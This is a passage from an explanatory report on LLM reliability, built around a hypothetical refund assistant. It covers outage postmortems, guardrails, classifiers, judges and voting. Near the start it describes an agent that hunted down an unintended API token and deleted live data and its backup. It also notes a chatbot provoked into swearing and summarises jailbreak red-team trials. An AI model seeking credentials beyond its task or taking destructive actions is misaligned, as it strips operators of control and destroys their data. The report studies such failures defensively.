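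Mahmoud Abdelwahab points out on Railway's blog that the request carried a valid token and that the API treated it like any other authorised command. The software therefore worked as designed. The weakest part was the token, which gave an agent with a small task in a test environment the power to destroy live data.

The agent's search for the token also shows why P(attempt) and P(allowed) may not be independent. An agent that lacks permission may look for another way to complete its task, and the persistence that leads it to make the attempt can also lead it to the password. Companies therefore have to limit every credential the agent can read, as well as the ones they give it.

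One deletion removed both the data and its backup, so the backup gave no protection, just as a second model gives none when it fails on the same requests as the first. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote his account before Railway found the missing data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered it by 27 April.

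Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours. This gives people two days to notice a deletion, though a broad token can still start one. The refund shop could use both kinds of protection. Its payment tool could reject any amount above the order's price and hold approved refunds for a few hours so that staff could cancel a wrong one.

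### When the serving software fails

A model can give worse answers even when nobody has changed the model or the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three faults in the software that ran them. This is the company's own account, but it gives more technical detail than companies usually publish.

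The first fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If 2% of messages are misrouted independently of each other, someone who sends 18 messages has a 30% chance of being affected. The actual misroutings weren't independent, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Some users therefore got a series of poor answers, and retrying would often have sent them back to the same faulty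 server.

The second fault was a wrong server setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. The third fault, in the code that selects the next token, had a longer history.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Different steps of the calculation used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. That search sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain models and batch sizes,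 so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Losing the most likely token is worse than the rounding differences in the earlier experiments, which changed the chosen token only when two candidates were nearly tied, because it can change the output even when one candidate is far more likely than the rest. If "approve" has a probability of 99% and the server drops it, the next token comes from the remaining 1%, and the customer may get a denial that had a very low probability. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

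Anthropic's tests before release should have caught these faults, but the company says the tests were too noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The routing fault was also hard to see in average scores. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers changes from right to wrong, average accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. On a test with 500 questions and 80% accuracy, chance alone gives the score a standard error of 1.8 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. As late as 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added another model to those affected.

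Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters. The refund shop could not do any of this for its provider, but it could send the same set of test messages every day and check whether the results change.

Failures that produce error messages are much easier to notice. OpenAI (2026) reports that an incompatible configuration update disrupted logins and other functions of ChatGPT and its API on 25 July 2026, in two periods of errors that lasted 51 and 34 minutes. Anthropic took 30 days to fix its routing fault because the affected customers were still getting answers.

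### Changes to prompts and models

Developers usually write a prompt by trying versions on one model until the results are good. The finished prompt compensates for that model's tendencies, and may overcompensate when the provider replaces the model. Suppose the refund model approves too readily, with "approve" leading "escalate" by 2 in the logits. The shop adds "Escalate if in doubt", which reduces the lead to 1. A new model approves less readily, and its lead without that sentence is only 0.5. If the sentence has the same effect on the new model, "escalate" now leads by 0.5, and at temperature zero the assistant escalates the request every time, although the shop hasn't changed its prompt. The new model may even work better without the added sentence.

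The team that Pan and colleagues interviewed stayed with older models because new ones broke its workflows. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes the same problem from the provider's side. The company writes that each model behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts Claude Code before every release. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so engineers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a user's request. The new line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

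The change passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic released it with the new model on 16 April. After users complained about quality, the engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. They found that the length limit caused a 3% drop on one test and withdrew it four days after its release.

The new line caused the same drop in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the problem wasn't an old prompt that suited one model and failed on another. The incident does show that an adjustment for one model can reach users of another. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such instructions to the model they are for, and has promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model separately and to release riskier changes gradually.

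Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program seem frozen. The company's tests had shown only slightly worse results. But users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the decision.

The other change removed old reasoning from a conversation after an hour without activity, to make it cheaper to resume. The removal should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. The agent kept working while losing its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. A half-finished program doesn't explain why its author wrote it that way, so it lacks some of what the next step needs, unlike the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

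The bug passed code reviews by people and software, and several kinds of automated tests. It appeared only in conversations left idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The table shows how long each of the six changes described in Anthropic's two accounts lasted.

| Change | Start | Fix or withdrawal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
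| Wrong server setting | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Repeated removal of old reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Paul and Nandy reported that silent degradation took an average of 4.2 days to notice. The durations of the provider's faults also include the time needed to find and fix the cause, so they aren't directly comparable with that average, but they suggest that a shop may have to live with such a fault for weeks. The 2025 faults affected customers who called the models directly through the API, as the refund assistant does, but the 2026 changes didn't.

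An older case shows how little a company may reveal about an update. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* quotes DPD as saying that the AI part of its chat had worked for years and an error had occurred after a system update the day before. DPD switched that part off, and customers could still reach human staff.

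DPD is the only source for this claim, and it didn't say in its statement what the update changed. Beauchamp had also asked for this behaviour. He told the chatbot to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred", and in the reply that Fortune (2024) quotes, it agreed to swear for the sake of being helpful. The update may have removed an instruction or a filter that would have stopped this, or the old version may have done the same for anyone who asked. DPD could have found out by sending Beauchamp's messages to both versions. If it had kept a list of such provocations and tried them before every update, it would probably have found the problem before a customer did.

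### An answer that contradicted the policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction, but didn't get it.

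*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had written and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

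In this case, the tribunal had a screenshot of the answer and part of the policy page, so the evidence doesn't depend on the company's account alone. An Air Canada employee had also admitted that the answer was misleading. But the tribunal had to decide who was responsible, not what had gone wrong inside the chatbot. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and it's possible that the chatbot didn't use a language model at all. Someone may have typed the wrong rule into a list of fixed answers.

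Either way, the airline lacked a safeguard that compared the chatbot's answer with the policy it linked to. The employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot used fixed answers, correcting that one answer would have solved the problem for every customer who received it. A language model could still get the rule wrong when the next customer worded the question differently, so a company that uses one has to check each answer before the customer reads it.

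## Trials of guardrails and output checks

A guardrail checks a model's input or output and blocks, repairs or flags whatever fails. Developers add one when they can't make the model itself reliable enough. But a guardrail is another component that can fail, either by missing a wrong answer or by blocking a right one.

### What each kind of check can detect

The refund assistant could use five kinds of check.

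| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | "I would approve this", when the payment tool accepts only "approve" | The wrong word in the right format |
| Rule-based check | A refund of $400 for a $40 kettle | A refusal that the customer didn't deserve |
| Trained classifier | Replies like the bad ones in its training examples, such as insults | Mistakes unlike those examples |
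| LLM judge | An approval that contradicts the policy passage | Mistakes that the judge would also make |
| Permission limit | Any payment above the limit | Wrong decisions within the limit |

Rule-based checks compare the output with facts the software already has. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX, describes a check that looks up each value in the source document, tolerates near matches, checks that related numbers add up and combines the results into a score. This works for amounts and order numbers but less well for the word "deny", because the policy passage doesn't contain the right decision for each customer.

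Permission limits work without checking the model's answer, and programmers can test them like any other code. They might have saved the data in the Replit and PocketOS cases, but a limit on payments doesn't help a customer whose refund the model wrongly denies.

### What a filter gains and what it costs

Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A filter blocks 80% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones.

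| | Passed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 950 good answers | about 921 | about 29 |
| 50 wrong answers | 10 | 40 |

The filter reduces the share of wrong answers among those customers receive from 5% to 1.1%, but it also reduces the number of good answers they receive from 950 to about 921. Its effect on R, the share of requests that end correctly, depends on what happens to the 69 or so requests it blocks. If they simply fail, R falls from 0.95 to 0.92, because a good answer now has to get through one more component. If the shop's staff take them over and handle them all correctly, R rises to 0.99.

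An experiment with robot agents fits this calculation well. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) gave the agents harmless tasks, and they completed 61.87% of them without a guard. One guard raised false alarms on 26.76% of the tasks. If the alarms affected easy and hard tasks equally, completion should fall to 61.87% · (1 − 0.2676), or 45.3%, and the agents completed 45.15%. When the guard also received the robot's camera image, its false alarms fell to 18.12%. The same calculation then gives 50.7%, and the agents completed 50.67%.

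Whether to accept this loss depends on how much each kind of failure costs. Let e be the share of wrong answers, d the share of those that the filter catches, and a the share of good answers that it blocks. If a wrong answer costs the shop C_w and a blocked one costs C_b in staff time, the filter pays for itself when

e · d · C_w > (e · d + (1 − e) · a) · C_b

In the example, the filter is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a blocked one, as a wrongly paid refund probably does. If a better model makes only five mistakes in 1,000 answers, the same filter catches four of them and blocks about 30 good answers, so a wrong answer has to do about 8.5 times as much harm as a blocked one. A filter that was worth using with an old model may therefore do more harm than good with a new one.

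The filter also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong answers occur because the retriever fetched the wrong policy passage. A filter that checks answers against the same passage will miss most of them. If it catches 3 of those 30 and 80% of the other 20, it stops 19 wrong answers instead of 40, and 31 reach customers. It still blocks about 29 good answers.

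### Forcing the right format

A format check can reject an answer after the model has written it, or the software can prevent the model from writing anything else. The second method is constrained decoding. Outlines, one of the programs that does this, turns the required format into a set of states and keeps track of which state the text has reached, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains. At each step it hides the tokens that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. If p_i is the original probability of an allowed token, its new probability is

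p_i / (sum of the probabilities of all allowed tokens)

Restricting the model's output to allowed words guarantees the format but can change the decision. Suppose the model is about to write "I would approve this". It gives "I" a probability of 90%, "escalate" 5%, "approve" 3% and "deny" 2%. If the software allows only the last three, their probabilities become 50%, 30% and 20%, and greedy decoding picks "escalate". Log-likelihood scoring of multiple-choice tests, which Hua and colleagues criticised, has the same weakness.

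Trials differ on how much constrained decoding reduces accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of requesting JSON, a common format for structured data, from the effect of enforcing it. The request alone changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points in three models. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In an early result, Qwen's accuracy was only 27.2% because its reasoning had been cut short.

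*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) concludes that enforcing output constraints helps weak models and often hurts strong ones. Enforcement raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowered that of Hermes-4-405B, a very large model, from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. Accuracy also fell by 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which is fifty times smaller than Hermes. This suggests that a model's size is a poor guide to whether constraints will help it.

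When the constraint applies may matter more. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) let six Qwen models reason freely and constrained only the final answer. It used the same reasoning with and without the constraint, so any difference had to come from the last step. On a task called LastLetter, the constraint raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.8 points. The refund model could explain its decision in ordinary prose before the software restricted its final answer to the three permitted words.

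Output in the right format can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a test of three models on 115 items, having the providers enforce the format changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement didn't guarantee valid JSON either. The share of valid output rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Anyone who asks a provider to enforce a format should still check the output.

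### Guards against harmful content

Most published trials of trained classifiers concern harmful requests and replies, such as instructions for making weapons. A classifier of this kind would pass a refund decision that is wrong but contains no harmful content.

False-alarm rates vary widely between tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation on its harmless prompts. *Exstill* (2026) found rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for three other public guards, compared with 9.8% for its makers' own guard. That guard scored within one point of the best rival, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on F1, which combines missed harm with false alarms, but flagged less than half as much harmless content. Guards with similar F1 scores can therefore differ greatly in how many good answers they block. *TRACE* (2026) also found that the balance between misses and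 false alarms differed greatly among 18 guards.

*GuardrailAgent* and *Exstill* both promote their own guards, and each used its own selection of harmless items. A guard that does well on ordinary questions may do badly on harmless questions that contain alarming words. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which also has its own product, tested a general model that had only instructions and no training for the task. The model missed 15% of 397 forbidden items and flagged 36% of 238 permitted ones, while a conventional trained classifier missed 3.5% and flagged 5.9%. Adding legal terms about crime to neutral questions greatly increased the general model's false alarms. The shop might see similar false alarms when customers write "this is fraud" to complain about a broken kettle.

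Anthropic has published the most extensive trials. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. They invited 405 people to try to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype was far too restrictive for a real product, because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

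An improved version blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to computing costs. The thousands of hours of human attacks were made against the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate. The improved version did better than the prototype on a sample of those attacks, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had designed them to beat it.

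Even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked messages are harmless. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 100 attacks. This filter would stop 95 of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it would also refuse about 3,800 harmless messages.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a successor that refused only 0.05% of real traffic. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their own table gives 0.073% for a previous-generation system and 0.036% for an intermediate one, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. The saving in computation is more impressive, since the new system needed about a fortieth as much as one of its predecessors. Human attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the intermediate system. This is weak evidence of progress,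 because if both systems were equally vulnerable, attackers would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts.

### Checks for unsupported answers

A filter that compares answers with source documents is closer to what the shop needs. *HalluGuard* (2025) presents a small model that classifies claims as supported or unsupported by documents. On RAGTruth, a collection of real model answers that people have checked, it caught 77.7% of the unsupported answers and passed 90.7% of the others. Its miss rate of 22.3% is close to that of the invented filter, but its false alarm rate of 9.3% is three times as high.

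The usefulness of such a filter depends on how often the answers are wrong. *K-FinHallu* (2026) includes a rare estimate from a system in use, a financial assistant in Korea. Human assessors flagged 960 of the assistant's 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Experts examined 434 of these and found that 224 contained made-up or unsupported content. If the other flagged answers were similar, about 21.9% of all the answers contained such content. The table applies HalluGuard's rates to 1,000 answers.

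| | 5% wrong | 21.9% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers blocked | 39 | 170 |
| Wrong answers passed | 11 | 49 |
| Good answers blocked | 88 | 73 |
| Share of blocked answers that were wrong | 31% | 70% |

Staff who reviewed the financial assistant's blocked answers would find a real error more than two thirds of the time. The answers blocked in the more accurate system would mostly be good, so reviewers might start to approve them without looking closely.

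Results on RAGTruth may also overstate how well the filter works. HalluGuard's rates of detecting bad claims and passing good ones averaged 84.2% on RAGTruth but only 75.7% across all the tests in its benchmark. Random guessing would average 50%.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four collections of answers. The detectors did much better on the collection with deliberately constructed errors than on those with errors that models had made naturally. A model's natural errors are ones it scored as plausible, so another model may score them as plausible too. All the detectors also did worse on longer documents, where their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by 0.09 to 0.23. A shop that tests its filter by inserting obvious mistakes into short answers will overestimate d.

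### Judges whose verdicts depend on wording

The shop could instead tell a general model to check each decision against the policy, but this judge might be as sensitive to the wording of its instructions as the refund model is.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. The judges received each item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and under the same instruction twice. Subtracting one rate of agreement from the other separates the effect of wording from random variation:

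effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on repeats

| Task | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two replies | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat an effect of less than two points as too small to matter, and acknowledge that they chose this threshold after seeing some results. When they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the first two tasks clearly exceeded it. The effect on coherence fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", so much of it came from the five-point scale. The shop should therefore ask its judge for a yes or no instead of a score. A larger judge may not be steadier, because size made no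 consistent difference within one family of three models.

A noisy judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. If a new wording turns a certain "yes" into a certain "no", agreement on repeats is 100%, agreement across wordings is zero, and the measured effect is −100 points. If the new wording instead lowers the chance of "yes" from 70% to 30%, two repeats agree 58% of the time and two different wordings 42%, so the measured effect is only −16 points. This happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly. When it judged coherence, it became less reliable, agreeing with itself 68.4% of the time instead of 99.8%, yet the measured effect of wording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

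The study tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions meant the same thing. It replaces a withdrawn version in which the correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Even so, the current version is better evidence than most experiments on rewording because it uses repeats as a baseline.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a larger effect with five wordings and five models. When the judges got the same instructions each time, their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.89. Across wordings it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its table. Among people in a study that used the reworded instructions, it was 0.80. When the judges ranked four models on a question-answering test, 43%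 of the rank positions differed between wordings, but the ranking on a chat test never changed.

Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how kappa is calculated. If a judge answers "yes" to 95% of items under each of two wordings and gives the same verdict on 92%, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone could produce almost all of that agreement. Many of the questions also asked about matters of taste, such as whether a reply was interesting. Answers to a factual question like "Did the kettle arrive broken?" should be more stable.

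Subasic and colleagues also combined the verdicts from the five wordings. Verdicts backed by more than half of the wordings matched human ratings better than a simple average did, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 compared with 0.54 to 0.55. But when they used the average for items without a majority, the advantage disappeared on two of the three datasets, so much of the gain probably came from leaving out the difficult items. The shop could therefore send a decision to its staff whenever two wordings of the judge's instructions give different verdicts.

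### Well-formed answers from bad evidence

A format check can make a failing system look like it is improving. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) built a chain in which GLM-5.2 made a decision about a consumer complaint, audited that decision and then handled any problem. The 60 cases came with complete evidence or with evidence that was compressed, partly missing or contradictory.

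| Evidence | Outputs in the right format | Outputs that also counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85 of 177 (48%) | 85 |
| Compressed, missing or contradictory | 385 of 536 (72%) | 0 |

A team that monitored only format errors would have seen fewer of them when the evidence got worse. Paul and Nandy's typed interfaces would also fail to detect this decline.

An output counted as successful only if the model itself had rated it valid, so the zero partly reflects the model marking its evidence as inadequate, as a careful assistant should. In the audit stage, the model detected the problem in all 141 well-formed outputs with damaged evidence, but the last stage recovered no cases. Detecting that the policy passage is missing doesn't restore it, so the shop needs a next step, such as another search or a member of staff. The system was also poor to begin with, since more than half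 of its outputs had the wrong format even with complete evidence.

### When several layers help

Defenders of guardrails reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, which together block what would pass through a hole in any one of them. If the filters miss errors independently, the share of wrong answers that gets through is

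e · (1 − d_1) · (1 − d_2) · …

The table shows what happens when the shop adds a second filter with the same rates as the one in the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers passed, of 50 | Good answers blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 | about 29 |
| Either of two independent filters can block | 2 | about 56 |
| Both independent filters must agree to block | 18 | about 1 |
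| Two filters that make identical mistakes | 10 | about 29 |

A second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses. If either layer can block on its own, the second also adds false alarms. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model without classifiers, 2% when a classifier checked the requests, and 0.5% when another checked the replies as well. The second classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the first. *GuardrailAgent* gained much less from its second check. On one model, checking replies as well as requests raised detection from 93.1% to 93.9%, so the second check caught only about one in nine of the attacks that the first had missed.

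Cunningham and colleagues directly tested whether combining different kinds of filter works better than combining filters of the same kind. One filter was a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal numbers instead of its text. The probe's scores were less similar to a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose how much weight to give each filter using the same attacks they used for the test, which may exaggerate the gain, though equal weights did almost as well.

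The final system also keeps false alarms low because the probe can't block anything itself. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic on to the classifier, and the two together blocked 0.05%. The shop could do the same by running a check that uses little compute on every decision and sending only the suspicious ones to a judge that uses more. Any bad decision the first check misses gets through, so that check must flag decisions more readily than the judge does.

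A second model can also correct answers instead of blocking them. Sakib and Das (2026) tested this in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* by showing one small model another model's reasoning before the first gave its final answer. On cybersecurity questions, this corrected 20 of Phi-3's wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. On networking questions, where Gemma-2 was already right 90.8% of the time, its accuracy fell by one percentage point. As with filters, the second model has more chances to do harm when more of the original answers are right.

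Adding layers also adds code that can fail. During Sharma and colleagues' trial, one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers, but a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Filters are better at stopping accidental errors than deliberate attacks, because attackers can learn from each refusal and keep trying until something gets through.

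For the refund assistant, a payment limit and an LLM judge are likely to miss different errors. The limit stops a $400 refund for a kettle even if the wording of the request leads both the model and the judge to approve it, while the judge may flag a refusal that contradicts the policy. A second judge that uses the same model and reads the same passage would probably add less.

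## Trials of retries and voting

A system can't be more reliable than the weakest component it needs, but that component can combine several calls to a model. The refund assistant could run its model again when a check flags the decision, or run it several times and take the most common decision, which researchers call self-consistency. It could also let several different models vote, or split the work into small steps and vote on each one. These methods help only if some attempts tend to succeed where others fail.

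### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes, and each run of the model is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right or exactly two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The three runs together act as one component with that reliability, which raises R for the whole assistant from 0.737 to 0.826.

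This calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. If the model is always right on half the requests and right 60% of the time on the other half, a single run still succeeds 80% of the time. But a majority vote of three runs raises success on the harder half only to 64.8%, so the average is 82.4%. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a request, a vote lowers success to 35.2%, because the wrong answer is more likely to win the majority.

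| Requests | One run | Three votes | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 1 |
| Half always right, half right 60% of the time | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.841 | 1 |
| Two thirds always right, one third right 40% of the time | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.667 |
| Four fifths always right, one fifth always wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With enough votes, each request gets the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore removes random error, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes that error consistent. Improvement is also slow in the second row, where the harder half would need about forty votes per request to reach 90%.

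Voting can also increase the effect of wording, as greedy decoding does. If one customer's phrasing gives p = 0.8 and another's gives 0.4, the gap is 40 points with one run and 54 points with three votes. All three runs use the same message, so voting can't cancel an error that the message causes.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. If "approve" is right and gets 40%, it beats "escalate" and "deny" at 30% each.

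### Several runs of one model

Wang and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known results for self-consistency, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning several times and the most common final answer is kept. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method improved results by 17.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 11.0% and 12.2% on two other tests.

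Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found much smaller gains. They ran 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters up to 30 times per question at a temperature of 0.4. They told the models to give the answer before any explanation. The table shows averages over the models.

| Test | One run right | At least one of 30 runs right | Gain from 30 votes instead of two |
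|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% | 0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 1.0 points |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points |

The third column is pass@30, which is also the highest score 30 attempts could reach with a perfect check. On average, the models failed all 30 attempts on 45.6% of GSM8K problems. If attempts were independent and all problems equally hard, 30 attempts with a 34.3% chance of success each would solve almost every problem.

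The small gains from voting follow from how consistent the models were. A very large vote moves the success rate on a question from p to either 0 or 1, a change that can't exceed 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all questions, this limit is equal to

(1 − consistency) / 2

where consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² that Rabanser and colleagues use. Version B of the refund assistant, with a consistency of 0.36, could gain at most 32 points from voting, and it would in fact gain 20. Version A always gives the same result for the same request, so it would gain nothing. In the experiment, the gains used on average only 11% to 21% of this limit.

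Two of the models reasoned before answering despite instructions not to. They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes, while the other models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. Their answers to the same question varied more between runs, which gave voting more chances to change the result. This may explain why the 2023 results were so much better, since those models also wrote out their reasoning. Raising the temperature didn't have the same effect. In one model, it increased the chance that at least one of 30 runs was right but left the accuracy of the vote unchanged, because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

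Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave each run the other runs' answers and had it revise its own. With five runs, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9% after two rounds of revision. But the number of other answers hardly mattered, since the gain was 26.5 points when each run was given one and 26.6 points when it was given 29. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering. A single run allowed five times as much output gained 12.4 points without any other answers.

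Averaging numerical estimates worked little better than voting. When the models guessed quantities to the nearest order of magnitude, averaging five runs of the same model reduced the error by only about 6%. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that repeated on every run. More than a quarter of the reference answers looked doubtful, but excluding them didn't change the pattern.

### Votes that can abstain

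A vote is more useful if the system can decline to answer when the runs disagree. Suppose the refund model decides a request only if three independent runs agree, and otherwise passes it to the staff. With p at 0.8, all three runs are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. More than 98% of the automatic decisions are right, but the staff handle 48% of the requests. Version A always fails on the same fifth of requests, so its runs always agree, the staff receive no requests, and 20% of the decisions are still wrong.

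Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested voting across repeated runs in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*. They call a question deceptive if many runs give the same wrong answer, and bewildering if the wrong answers vary. Requiring more runs to agree filters out the varied errors but does little about a wrong answer that many runs share.

With 50 runs of Llama3-70B and no written reasoning, the share of correct answers among those given rose from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on longer calculations, but overall accuracy didn't improve. Runs of a smaller model extracted three facts about each patient from 500 heart-surgery reports.

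| Fact to extract | One run correct | Vote correct | Given answers correct with a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart's pumping capacity | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 74% | 93% |

These results were measured, not calculated, and the improvement for valve leakage is large. A stricter threshold can never increase the number of correct answers, so if the vote was right on 74% of the reports and 93% of the remaining answers were correct, the system left at least a fifth of the reports unanswered. The same calculation for multiplication gives at least 30%. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe the loss of answers as relatively modest, and a hospital that has people to read the difficult reports could accept it.

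The task suits voting because each fact has one correct value and a program can compare the answers. The shop could also use voting to choose between "approve", "escalate" and "deny", but not directly to choose the text of a reply.

### Programs that failed together

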